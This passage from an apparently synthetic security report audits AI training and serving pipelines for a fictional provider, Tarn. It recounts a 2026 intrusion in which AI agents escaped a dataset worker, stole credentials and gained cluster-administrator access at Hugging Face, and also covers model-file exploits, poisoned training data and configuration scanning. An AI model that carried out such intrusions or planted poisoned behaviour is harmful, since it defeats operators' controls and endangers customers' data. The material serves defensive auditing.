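An auditor reading the role file could have spotted the problem, an automated scanner might have flagged it, and someone reading published material may also have been able to find it. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents examined the storage driver's source code and role configuration at 15:17 UTC on July 11, fifty minutes before the first confirmed command on a worker. If that order is correct, they could probably read the role from outside the cluster. But Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, reports that they read a credential inside a worker at 10:10 that morning, in which case they could have found the configuration after getting in.

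**The cluster had no policy against privileged pods.** trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, which follows Hugging Face's account, reports that the agents used the storage driver's permissions to create a privileged pod with the node's disk mounted, then gained root on the node. They then spread to eleven nodes using pods that restarted themselves, so deleting the pods alone would not have removed the agents. Kubernetes' built-in check, set to its baseline level, would have rejected the privileged pod.

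That would have been enough only where the policy applied. Operators commonly exempt system namespaces from the baseline level because storage drivers and network software need privileged pods. AWS's guidance accordingly covers limiting privileged containers only outside those namespaces. An intruder who can create pods in any namespace can choose an exempt one. In OpenAI's account, an agent also gained root by entering a privileged program that was already running, which a check on new pods cannot prevent. The accounts may describe different episodes, since many agents were at work. For the episode in OpenAI's account, the useful control would have been a tighter limit on what a node's credentials can do.

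An invited tester could have found the missing policy by submitting a harmless pod that the cluster should have rejected. An auditor with the policy files could have seen that none of them forbade such a pod, but would also have needed the list of exemptions.

**One credential for many clusters.** The agents used root access on a node and the credentials they had gathered to read the cluster's Secrets, one of which held 136 keys. Encrypting stored Secrets does not prevent this, because Kubernetes decrypts them for any account with permission to read them.

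One of the 136 was the credential of an internal connector that gave staff and programs access to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had used the same credential for many clusters and had put it in Kubernetes' built-in administrators' group. Delinea reports that the agents held administrator rights on two clusters within one second of using it, and reached most of the others that accepted it. OpenAI confirms only administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. The difference matters for judging the harm, but the credential allowed the same access however much of it the agents used.

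A separate credential for each cluster, with a narrower role, would have confined the breach to far fewer machines, but the other 135 keys would still have been lost. One of those was a reusable key to the company's private network. Tailscale, which makes the network software, says the agents used the key to enrol 181 devices, and argues that a long-lived key of this kind was unnecessary. Only an invited reviewer could have found these problems. The reviewer could have seen the role binding in the cluster, but might have discovered the reused credential only by comparing clusters or asking the engineers who set them up.

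OpenAI says it took under 13 hours to get from running code in one worker to having administrative access across several clusters. Delinea's timeline runs from 10:10 to 22:43 on July 11, which is consistent with that total, although OpenAI dates several of the same steps some hours later.

### What the agents reached and what stopped them

According to Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents reached was a set of test solutions in five datasets. They also read operational records related to customers' searches. OpenAI adds that they downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and several cloud services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets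 or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and says the company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.

The accounts conflict on what data the agents accessed with forged identity tokens. The agents had stolen a signing key that let them issue valid tokens. Delinea says the agents were seen using these tokens to read only their own private datasets, but OpenAI says an agent used one to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to one of the tests, so it may be among the five datasets that Hugging Face counted, but it was not the agents' own data.

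Several limits held throughout. The permissions of the node's cloud role blocked every change the agents attempted through the cloud's interface. Other rules denied 84 operations against stored credentials and cluster keys. The agents could never reach the main site's production database, because it accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses. This network control worked even though the agents had administrator rights elsewhere.

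A network policy on the workers would probably have helped less. OpenAI describes a script that fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face. A worker that reads Hugging Face datasets presumably needs that connection, so a rule blocking the rest of the internet would have left the agents' channel open.

Hugging Face's repairs closely match the attack chain. It closed the two routes in the dataset worker, blocked metadata access, tightened its admission controls, and shut down the shared connector to rebuild it. It also gave more programs their own identities in place of stored keys. Delinea judged that the largest job was replacing credentials, including those on clusters the agents had never entered. Hugging Face also rebuilt one core cluster from scratch as a precaution. Delinea attributes the amount of work to long-lived shared keys, because nobody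 can prove where such a key was not used. Delinea sells a remedy, but its explanation is convincing, because the owner has to clean up nearly everything a breach could have reached, whatever the intruder did.

### Ordinary weaknesses at machine speed

Hugging Face itself calls the weaknesses familiar and says a capable human attacker could have exploited them. The record supports this. Avrahami's warning about escapes that lead to administrator rights was four years old, and the route through the metadata service had been public for three years. Elastic, a company that sells detection software, also calls the path familiar and says its existing rules check for such behaviour. OpenAI writes of agents defeating "hardened production environments". That description is hard to reconcile with a cluster that had no policy against privileged pods and shared an administrator credential with neighbouring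 clusters.

Delinea accepts that the weaknesses were old but argues that finding a path through them now takes far less effort. Security teams usually judge findings one at a time and tolerate those that seem hard to exploit alone, assuming that few attackers will spend weeks looking for a combination that works. Agents can try thousands of combinations, so a permission that was tolerable when attackers were slow may no longer be.

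The 17,600 actions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 4,914 of them, more than a quarter, to July 9 and 10, before the agents got into Hugging Face's workers. Much of the agents' effort went into reaching the internet and keeping channels open. Delinea counts only 271 actions in the phases that reached the company's internal systems, and a small human team could have carried those out. But most of the agents' actions failed, and such a team could not easily have made the thousands of failed attempts around those 271.

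The agents' speed made a clearer difference to detection. On Saturday, July 11, Hugging Face's monitoring correctly connected the signals of the attack but did not rate them as urgent or call the engineer on duty. The agents needed less than a day, whereas an intruder who took two weeks over the same steps would have given staff many working days to notice the alert. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. Even with that change, staff would have had only hours to understand the attack and respond, while the limits on the cloud role and the production database worked without human intervention.

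The ordinary-weakness reading explains why the chain existed, and the machine-speed reading is a good reason to remove its links. Neither calls for a new kind of permission review. Tarn's review would still start with the converter that opens customers' files and follow every credential that program could obtain. But Tarn should no longer treat a storage role with too much power as a minor finding just because an intruder would first need a foothold on the node. It should assume that someone will eventually get that foothold, and remove the right to create pods before then.

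## Fine-tuning and serving pipelines

Tarn's converter opens files written by strangers, serves every customer, and runs under an account with permissions that no customer has. Many programs in a fine-tuning and serving pipeline are also shared, privileged, and exposed to untrusted input. If such a program mishandles its input, the sender may gain the program's permissions, which can extend to other customers' data because the program is shared. A provider can reduce the danger by accepting simpler input, running a separate copy of the program for each customer, or removing some of the program's permissions.

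### From upload to answer

The table follows one fine-tuning job at Tarn, from the customer's upload to the first answer from the finished model.

| Step | What the customer controls | What the program can touch | What an auditor should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The file's contents, size and name | The store for all customers' uploads | Who owns the store, and can a customer influence where a file lands? |
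| Parsing | Everything the parser reads | Uploads, and any credentials in the parser's pod | Can any accepted format run code, and what could that code reach? |
| Scheduling | The choice of base model and a few settings | The right to start programs in the cluster | Which customer settings end up in a pod's definition? |
| Training | The examples, and through them the adapter's numbers | Base weights, uploads, the adapter store | Do a job's credentials open one customer's files or everyone's? |
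| Storing the adapter | The adapter's numbers, indirectly | Files that the inference servers will load | Who else can write there, and what checks a file before loading? |
| Registry | The model's name | The records that link model names to adapter files | Who can edit a record, and would anyone notice? |
| Serving | Prompts, request settings and timing | Other customers' requests and adapters | What do requests share, and how fast does Tarn patch the server? |

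Customers control names as well as the contents of their files. The name the law firm gives its model may end up in a file path, a database query and a pod's definition, and some characters have a special meaning in each of these. Tarn can avoid the problem by generating its own identifier for the model and showing the firm's chosen name only on the website.

Training is riskier than its plain input suggests, because Tarn's training program keeps running between jobs and may handle the law firm's documents minutes before a competitor's. An auditor should also ask what the program clears from memory and disk after each job.

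### Files that run code when opened

A trained model is mostly numbers, which a computer can read without executing any code. But many Python programs save models with pickle, a built-in module that stores whole program objects. To rebuild an object, pickle follows instructions in the file, which can include calls to arbitrary code. In *Pickle in the Middle*, a study for Unit 42, Hadad (2026) points out that this code runs as soon as a program loads the file, before any validation.

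Scanning a file without loading it helps only if the provider acts on the result. When Wiz tested Hugging Face in 2024, the company scanned uploaded pickle files and marked those it considered dangerous, but would still run them on request because so many of its users depended on the format.

Dataset loaders can run code for a similar reason. Datasets come in many layouts, so some loaders accept a script that fetches and arranges the data, and others evaluate expressions in a configuration file. Either design allows a dataset to include code that runs when it is loaded. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first ran their code through a dataset's configuration.

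Safetensors, the other widely used model format on Hugging Face, stores a list of tables with their names and sizes, followed by the raw numbers. The file contains no instructions, so a loader only copies the numbers into memory. A malformed file could still exploit a bug in the loader, but an attacker would have to find one, whereas pickle runs code as a normal feature. Safetensors also protects only the weights. A model's folder may also contain Python code for an unusual architecture, which some loaders will run if their settings allow it. Training examples are easier for Tarn to handle safely because it can accept plain text, with one prompt and one answer per line, and reject everything else.

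Sandboxed parsing limits the damage if an attacker takes over the parser despite other precautions. Tarn would start a fresh, isolated environment for each upload, give it only that file, with no network access or credentials, collect the converted file and destroy the environment. The attacker would then have access only to their own upload. They could still write anything into the converted file, so the training program must check it as strictly as if it had come directly from the customer.

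### What customers' code could reach in 2024

In 2024, Wiz's researchers studied several AI services, starting with the access any customer had. At Hugging Face, they copied the public model GPT-2, modified it to run their code when loaded, and uploaded it as a private model. When they requested a prediction, the service loaded the model and ran their code, which gave them control of a pod in a cluster on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

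From there the researchers obtained the node's identity through the instance metadata service, listed the pods in the cluster and read the secrets attached to their own pod. They do not report opening another customer's model. Wiz recommended closing this route, but the agents in the July 2026 intrusion used the same one from a different Hugging Face service. An auditor who hears that a provider has fixed a flaw should therefore ask which clusters have the fix.

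The researchers also examined Spaces, where customers supply a recipe from which Hugging Face builds and runs an application. The running application was well confined, but during the build, code in the recipe could reach an internal registry that also held other customers' container images, and could replace any of them. A tester who examined only running applications would have missed this. Wiz advised requiring authentication for internal registries and limiting access to them. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on mitigations and later adopted Wiz's scanning product.

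SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, let customers run their own code by design. According to *SAPwned*, Wiz's researchers submitted an ordinary workflow file, and SAP's cluster started a pod running their program. A filter blocked nearly all traffic from the pod to the internal network. SAP's admission policy rejected obviously dangerous settings, such as running as root, but let customers choose any other user ID, including the one the filter ran under. The filter's rules exempted its own traffic, so the researchers' program could reach the internal network by running under that ID.

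Several services on that network required no password. Six file shares held code and training data in folders sorted by customer. A logging service exposed the cloud keys to its own storage. Tiller, part of an old version of the installation tool Helm, exposed credentials for reading and changing SAP's container images. It also installed whatever anyone on the network sent it, which the researchers used to become administrators of the cluster. They could then read the credentials for outside cloud accounts that customers had stored with SAP. The detailed account shows them reading their own test account's credentials, and Wiz says that no customer data was compromised.

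Wiz reported the flaws on January 25, 2024. SAP deployed a first fix on February 16, but Wiz bypassed it on February 28 using two new flaws. An auditor who asked between those dates could have been told in good faith, but wrongly, that SAP had fixed the problem. SAP had fixed all the flaws by May 15.

SC Media counts SAP as the third AI service where Wiz found customers poorly isolated, after Hugging Face and Replicate. The results apply most directly to services whose customers can run code. A customer of Tarn would first have to compromise the converter or the inference server. After that, Tarn's internal network would matter as much as SAP's did. Wiz argues that passwords on SAP's internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

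### When write access becomes code execution

More recent findings on the large cloud companies' training platforms often involve a file that one step of the pipeline writes and a later step uses without checking. An attacker who can change the file in between may not need to run any code in the first step.

In 2025, Orca Security reported that Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's training platform, kept the scripts that start each pipeline step in a linked storage account. Anyone who could write to that account could change a script, which then ran with the permissions of the training machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* reports that, under default settings, this could lead to control of the customer's whole Azure subscription. The attacker first needed access to the customer's storage, so the main risk came from insiders and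 stolen storage credentials. An auditor who reviewed storage and machine permissions separately could have approved both and missed the flaw.

Hadad found a flaw in Google's Vertex AI that could expose one customer's model to another. Google's Python library uploads a model to a storage area called a bucket, and Google's service then loads the model from there. If the user didn't specify a bucket, the library derived a name from the user's project and region and used any existing bucket with that name, without checking who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project's identifier, which is often public, could create the bucket first. The library would then upload the victim's model to the attacker's bucket.

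The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service read it. Hadad automated the replacement, which started in less than a second, and used pickle to run code where Google served the victim's model. The attack worked only if the default bucket did not yet exist in that region. An auditor reading the victim's code would have seen only a default setting. Google completed the fix in version 1.148.0, released in April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no attacks using the flaw.

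Google had already made the same kind of mistake in another part of the library. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments, which could have the same result, and list versions before 1.133.0 as affected. Hadad found the upload flaw in the later versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, so the fact that a company has corrected one instance of a mistake doesn't necessarily mean it has searched for others.

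Other flaws in Vertex AI involved powerful accounts. In 2024, SC Media reported that customers' training jobs ran with the broad permissions of a Google-managed service account, which could have exposed fine-tuned models. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026) reports that users with few permissions could take over such accounts in two other parts of the platform. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) reports that an attacker could steal a user's credentials from a notebook machine, with little action by the victim.

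Researchers study the large platforms closely, and the platforms' owners publish bulletins, so this record does not show that Google's platform is less secure than a small provider's. If nobody has published a flaw in Tarn's pipeline, that is most likely because nobody outside Tarn has looked for one.

### What a signature on a file proves

A signature can reveal that someone replaced a file between two steps, provided the attacker cannot also make signatures. Amazon's Python library for its SageMaker training platform used HMAC, which computes a short tag, t = HMAC(k, m), from a file m and a secret key k. The program that later opened the file repeated the calculation and rejected the file if the tags differed. Because the same key makes and checks tags, anyone who learns k can produce a valid tag for any file.

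The library disclosed this key in several places. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026), a February entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, says the key appeared in the response to a routine request for a training job's details. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026), from May, reports that other routine requests also returned the key among the container settings. One loader opened pickled files without checking a tag. In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) added that the key was readable in pipeline definitions. The attacker always needed write access to the relevant storage as well, so these flaws mattered mostly between users of the same AWS account.

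For version 3 of the library, AWS's September fix replaces the shared key with a key pair. The private key stays on the user's machine and creates signatures, and the public key checks them, so an attacker gains nothing by reading the public key in the pipeline definition. Installing the new version is not always enough, because models built with the versions affected in May can keep the old key in their settings until their owners rebuild them, and existing pipeline definitions also need updating. An auditor who checks only the library's version could miss these outdated models and definitions.

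Even a well-protected signature proves only that someone with access to the signing process approved the file. On October 21, 2026, the official release pipeline for the LiteLLM gateway software built, signed and published a version containing malware that stole credentials. According to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), staff had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool in May. They noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. In October an attacker used the key to enter the tool, which held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker then used that access to steal two engineers' tokens.

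A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that it could publish more often, and one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used the owner's token to point the release process at malicious code, then started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. The resulting release had a valid signature. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule anyway.

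LiteLLM froze the package after about an hour and 45 minutes, and took almost another hour to remove the container images. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) quotes a Wiz count of about 49,000 downloads of the package in that time. The count includes automated systems and repeat installations, so the number of victims is unknown. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26, but attackers were trying stolen AWS credentials within four and a half hours of the release.

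If Tarn had pinned its gateway to the digest of an older image, it would not have installed the malicious version automatically. Waiting a few days before adopting new releases would also have helped, but it delays security fixes. An auditor should ask how Tarn decides when to update, and how it would make an exception for an urgent patch.

### Many customers in one inference server

During serving, the inference server adds new requests to the running batch as others finish, so the mix of customers sharing a batch keeps changing. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server may compute the intermediate results for that text once and use them for both. This reuse can make the second answer start sooner, and an outsider can sometimes detect the difference by timing requests.

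Adapters make the bookkeeping harder. For a request i, the server computes Wx + BᵢAᵢx, where x is the data moving through the model, W is the shared base weights, and Bᵢ and Aᵢ are the two thin matrices of that customer's adapter. The server can use the same W for every request in a batch, but it must match each request to the right adapter. GPU memory may hold only some of the adapters, so the server loads and removes them as requests arrive. Stored intermediate results also depend on the adapter. If the server reused the law firm's results for another customer who sent the same text, that customer's answer would partly come from the firm's private model.

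Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested whether servers do this bookkeeping correctly under strain. Their program, GRIEF, is a fuzzer, which generates many varied inputs and looks for failures. Most fuzzers vary a single file or request, but GRIEF varies a timed sequence of requests, changing when each one starts, overlaps with others or breaks off. It favours sequences that put the server under unusual strain, for instance by filling the key-value cache and then sending a burst of requests that compete for it.

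Wrong answers are harder to recognise than crashes, because a language model's output can vary for harmless reasons. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious sequence with randomness turned off and finds the first position p where the new answer differs from the old one. It then computes

Δ = Lₚ(new token) − Lₚ(old token),

where Lₚ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token at that position during the replay. If the old token is still among the likeliest candidates and Δ is very small, the two were almost tied, and GRIEF treats the difference as noise. A large gap suggests that something other than the prompt influenced the answer. Where the server reports how it uses its cache, GRIEF can also check directly for improper reuse.

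Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed ten, and two received CVE numbers. The breakdown by type covers only 13: seven cases of corrupted data or failed isolation, four of severe slowdown, and two of crashes or hangs. All ten confirmed bugs are among these 13, and they include all seven cases of corrupted data or failed isolation.

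To study one isolation failure, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model school math problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. In one example, the model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but it left a 24 out of the final sum and answered 63 in all ten trials with the triggering request. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error.

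The attacker could not choose the false answer. When the researchers replaced the triggering request's text with unrelated text, the wrong answers did not change. The paper at one point describes a wrong value as copied from another request, but its example and these replays look more like damaged context than leaked text. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a threat to integrity but weak evidence of one to confidentiality. Cloudflare's incident with SGLang, which exposed cached data across requests, is stronger evidence that such faults can break confidentiality on a live service.

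In the slowdown test, eight simulated customers sent requests to vLLM while an attacker repeatedly sent a valid but unusual request, never more than one at a time. Before the attack, the customers completed 3,618 requests, with a median wait of 12 milliseconds for the first token. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The attacker's request created extra work for the loop that runs the whole server, and the operating system kept interrupting that loop. Performance returned to normal when the attack stopped. Limiting each customer's concurrent requests would not have prevented the slowdown, because the attacker needed only one.

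SGLang's scheduler keeps a list of active adapters. A particular mix of valid requests made this list differ from the set the server had loaded, and the server crashed when it detected the mismatch. GRIEF found the request sequence in about two minutes, and replaying it crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. Because the crash came some time after the requests that caused it, the logs just before it showed mostly normal activity.

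Zhao and colleagues tested only particular versions of the software on their own servers, and an attacker could not pick a victim. The damage the bugs could do at Tarn would depend on its settings and on which customers share a server. Only two of the 15 findings had a CVE number when the paper appeared, so an auditor checking version numbers against public catalogues could have found no known CVE for a vLLM installation that had several of the others.

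### Gateways as stores of credentials

A gateway that forwards requests to several model companies needs a key for each of them. It also issues its own keys to users and holds the password to the database that stores them. Companies install gateways such as LiteLLM partly so that their other programs don't need separate keys. This is sensible, but it puts the keys in one program that has to accept requests from many people.

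Microsoft (2026) described three attacks on AI infrastructure that August, including one on a LiteLLM gateway reachable from the internet. Microsoft thinks the attackers probably combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands on the gateway, and the other, in a web library that LiteLLM uses, could let a request bypass the login. The attackers read the gateway's settings from inside it, and these can hold the model companies' keys, the gateway's master key and the database password. They used the password to copy the tables of model settings and user keys, and they set up the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

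The second attack targeted RAGFlow, a document-search system. The intruders altered the application to send them every model-provider key that users entered afterwards. Replacing stolen keys would not have been enough, because the altered application would have captured the new ones too. The third attack targeted Kestra, which runs automated workflows. The Kestra installation had access to the control interface of the machine's container software, which let the attackers read other containers' settings, including any passwords in them.

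Microsoft does not say how many organizations suffered such attacks, and its article promotes its own security products. Other reports support the claim that attackers seek out gateways. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in June the security company Darktrace observed an intruder mining cryptocurrency on a LiteLLM machine with access to Amazon's hosted models. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports sustained attacks on decoy LiteLLM servers and other AI services over 90 days. Attacks on decoys show that attackers are looking for these systems, but not how often they succeed against real companies.

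Microsoft recommends keeping a gateway's management pages off the internet, storing the model companies' keys in a separate secret store, limiting the gateway's database permissions, and blocking unneeded outgoing connections. A secret store would have kept the keys out of the settings the attackers read. But the gateway must still fetch a key to use it, so an intruder who controls the gateway may be able to fetch it too. Spending limits and quick replacement of stolen keys reduce the damage.

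Tarn serves its own model, so its gateway doesn't need keys from other companies. The gateway does check customers' keys, and anyone who stole the law firm's key could use the firm's private adapter. Tarn can store a fingerprint of each customer key instead of the key, since the fingerprint is enough to check it. This protects the keys if someone copies the database, but it would not stop an intruder inside the gateway from collecting keys and prompts as they arrive.

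### Poisoned data in a sound pipeline

Suppose the law firm's finished model recommends a particular insurer whenever a client asks about liability. An intruder may have replaced the adapter in Tarn's storage, which would be a pipeline compromise. Or someone at the firm, or at a company that sold it training examples, may have added a few hundred such recommendations to the training file before the upload, which would be data poisoning. The firm sees the same behaviour either way, but if the data was poisoned, Tarn's programs worked correctly and its permissions may have been perfect.

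Fingerprints can help to distinguish a file that was changed in the pipeline from one that was poisoned before upload. Tarn can record a fingerprint of the upload when it arrives and another when the converter reads it, and do the same for the converted file and the adapter as they pass from step to step. If two fingerprints that should match do not, the file changed between those two points. With poisoned data, the fingerprints all match because the file was already malicious when Tarn took the first one.

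Even if the fingerprints match, a compromised training program could have read the right examples and still written a malicious adapter. Tarn could investigate by retraining on a machine it trusts and comparing how the two models behave. The weights might differ slightly even without tampering, because of rounding on GPUs. If the retrained model no longer mentions the insurer, the original training program is the more likely cause. If it still does, the cause is more likely to be the examples or the base model.

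The categories overlap when an intruder edits the law firm's examples in Tarn's storage before training begins. The intruder has poisoned the data by compromising the pipeline, and an infrastructure audit can find the permission that allowed the edit. The audit will usually miss examples that were poisoned before they were uploaded. An auditor might notice an upload from an unfamiliar account, but a file from the employee who always sends them looks normal in every log. Finding the poisoned examples requires reading the training data or testing the model's answers, and a test reveals a hidden behaviour only if it includes a question that triggers it.

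Tarn's base model could have the same problem on a larger scale. If someone poisoned its training data before the developer released the model, all of Tarn's customers would receive the affected model, and its fingerprint would still match the developer's published copy.

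## Configuration files as evidence

Some of the weaknesses that the agents exploited at Hugging Face, such as the storage driver's overly broad role, were visible in configuration files beforehand. But these files record what engineers intended to run, which may differ from the running system that an attacker faces.

The declared configuration of a service is what its files specify, including machines, networks and permissions. The running state is what exists in production at a given moment. Drift is a difference that has arisen between the two.

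A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting in software that otherwise works as intended, whereas a software vulnerability is a mistake in the program itself. NVIDIA had to fix the vulnerability in its container hook, while Hugging Face's lack of a policy against privileged pods was a misconfiguration that only Hugging Face could correct. The US standards institute NIST defines misconfiguration more broadly to include "suboptimal" settings that may lead to vulnerabilities, and *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition. Many misconfigurations in this broader sense give an attacker nothing to exploit.

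An assessor can look up a program's version in the CVE catalogue, but no comparable catalogue exists for Kubernetes settings. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger et al., 2026) compares eight hardening guides and identifies 190 distinct recommendations. The guides from different organizations do not contradict one another, but even the most widely used one leaves out more than 50 recommendations found in the others. A provider that says it follows "Kubernetes best practices" should therefore specify which guide it means.

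### What each kind of file proves

A Dockerfile contains the instructions for building a container image. It names an existing image to start from and lists the steps that turn it into the new one, such as copying files and installing libraries. An assessor can learn from Tarn's Dockerfile which components Tarn meant to use, but not exactly what went into the image, because many steps fetch whichever version of a library is current on the day of the build.

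In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 image builds that had succeeded in 2023, less than two years after the originals, and 72% still worked. They could compare the installed packages with those in the original image in 1,096 cases, and every package had the same version in only 70 of them. An assessor who rebuilds Tarn's image and scans the result may therefore be examining different libraries from the ones Tarn runs. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build images from 2,000 public repositories containing a Dockerfile. Of these, 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those produced an identical one when rebuilt with default settings.

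A Kubernetes manifest declares objects that a cluster should contain. Once someone applies it, Kubernetes keeps adjusting the cluster to match, so a manifest is better evidence of what is running than a Dockerfile is. But it doesn't determine everything a program does. Bufalino and colleagues installed 287 open-source applications in a test cluster and compared the network ports that each one declared with those it opened. They found 188 cases of open ports that the manifests did not declare, and 67 of declared ports that were not open. In Concourse, a tool for building software, the undeclared ports carried commands to worker programs. Any pod in the cluster could connect to these ports, and the researchers used them to start their own containers.

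Such mismatches can also be deliberate. Wikimedia's engineers declare only the ports that other components need, and one of their tools generates network policies from those declarations. An assessor who didn't know about this convention might have reported the mismatches as faults.

Terraform is the most widely used tool for infrastructure code. As Yang, Guan and colleagues explain in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), it also keeps a state file, a record of the resources it manages and their properties when it last checked. The cloud company holds the actual state, which engineers have to query one resource at a time. Terraform can detect changes to a machine it manages, but it cannot detect a machine that someone created outside Terraform. A repository and state file that agree may therefore both omit part of the service.

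### One manifest with four faults

Suppose Tarn runs its converter from this manifest:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: converter
  namespace: fine-tuning
spec:
  serviceAccountName: pipeline-admin
  containers:
  - name: converter
    image: registry.tarn.example/converter:latest
    securityContext:
      runAsUser: 0
      privileged: true
```

A second file binds the account `pipeline-admin` to `cluster-admin`, a built-in role that allows every request to Kubernetes.

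| Faulty line | What it permits | What a scanner looks for | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|---|
| `runAsUser: 0` | The program runs as root in its container, and may still be root if it escapes | User 0, or no setting that forbids root | `runAsUser: 10001` |
| `privileged: true` | The program can use the machine's devices and most of the kernel's powers | The value `true` | `privileged: false` |
| `image: …/converter:latest` | Anyone who can write to the image registry can change the program without editing this file | The tag `latest`, or a missing digest | `image: …/converter@sha256:…`, with the full digest |
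| `serviceAccountName: pipeline-admin` | An intruder in the pod can control the whole cluster | A binding, in another file, to a powerful role | `serviceAccountName: converter` |

A careless repair can leave each fault in place. If Tarn deletes the `runAsUser` line, the program runs as whichever user the image specifies, which is often root. Adding `runAsNonRoot: true` makes Kubernetes refuse to start it as root. Replacing `latest` with a version number passes some scanners' checks, but someone can still move that tag to another image. The new service account should have no role bound to it, because the converter makes no requests to Kubernetes. Tarn can also set `automountServiceAccountToken: false`, which keeps the account's credentials out of the pod.

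The faults also overlap. An attacker who took over this converter with a malicious upload could use privileged mode to take control of the machine. If Tarn corrected only that line, the attacker could still use the service account to create a new privileged pod elsewhere.

Even a fully corrected manifest leaves much unknown. The image could contain an outdated library or a password that someone copied in by accident. The manifest also doesn't show the cluster-wide admission policies. A strict policy would have rejected the privileged converter, so the faulty version would never have run. With no policy, the cluster might accept an equally dangerous pod from another file. Manifests usually refer to passwords and keys by name, so a reader cannot tell who else can read them or whether Tarn uses the same key in several clusters, as Hugging Face did. Someone may also have changed the live cluster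 by hand since Tarn applied the file.

### How scanners and language models review files

A rule-based scanner reads a manifest as a tree of settings and checks it against a list of rules. The rule for privileged mode finds each container's `privileged` setting and warns if the value is `true`. Other rules warn when a setting is missing. The same version of the scanner always gives the same result for the same manifest, and a person can check the line it points to. However, the scanner finds only the faults its rules describe.

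Krieger and colleagues tested ten such scanners on 241 manifests, which covered 79 recommendations and each contained one deliberate fault in an otherwise safe configuration. The best scanner, KICS, detected violations of 54% of the recommendations, and the worst detected 24%. More rules did not necessarily mean better coverage. Polaris covered 52% of the recommendations with 44 rules, while Kubescape covered 43% with 262. No scanner detected more than 12 of the 26 faults involving roles and service accounts, although faults of this kind caused much of the damage at Hugging Face. None detected when a namespace lacked the labels that set the level Kubernetes' built-in admission check enforces.

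The researchers also calculated an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of warnings that are correct, with recall R, the share of faults that the scanner finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The scanners' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The test excluded purely commercial products and used each scanner's default rules, so a provider with its own rules could do better. But a provider's statement that "our manifests pass a security scan" is weak evidence unless the provider names the scanner and the rules. Severity ratings also varied, with one scanner rating a container's missing read-only setting as informational and another rating it critical.

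A language-model reviewer receives the file as text and produces a judgement or a suggested correction without a fixed list of rules. If it receives two files, it can connect a service account in one with a role in the other and explain why the combination is dangerous. It can also misread a setting or give different answers to the same question.

Ghorab and Saied (2026), in *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, trained several models to detect Kubernetes misconfigurations. The paper, first presented at a 2025 conference and posted online in September 2026, sorts misconfigurations into seven categories. The best model achieved an F1 score above 0.99 on one dataset, but three rule-based scanners had labeled that dataset, so the score measures how well the model matches them. On 2,097 files from a public collection, the three scanners together found 1,686 distinct misconfigurations and the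 model reported 3,209. Ghorab and Saied take this as evidence that the model finds problems the scanners miss, which may be partly true, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the reports were correct. The model had the most trouble with roles and permissions, where scanners are also weak.

Language models may be more useful when they also receive evidence from the running system. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o manifests and condensed logs of Kubernetes requests, network traffic and programs' activity, then used a series of prompts to have the model remove permissions that the logs did not show in use. It achieved F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.96 when tightening existing roles, network policies and deployments, but was tested on only two applications. The method could remove a permission that Tarn needs only to recover from a rare failure, because its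 use may not appear in a month of logs. It also requires access that someone reading published files does not have.

### What studies of public files have counted

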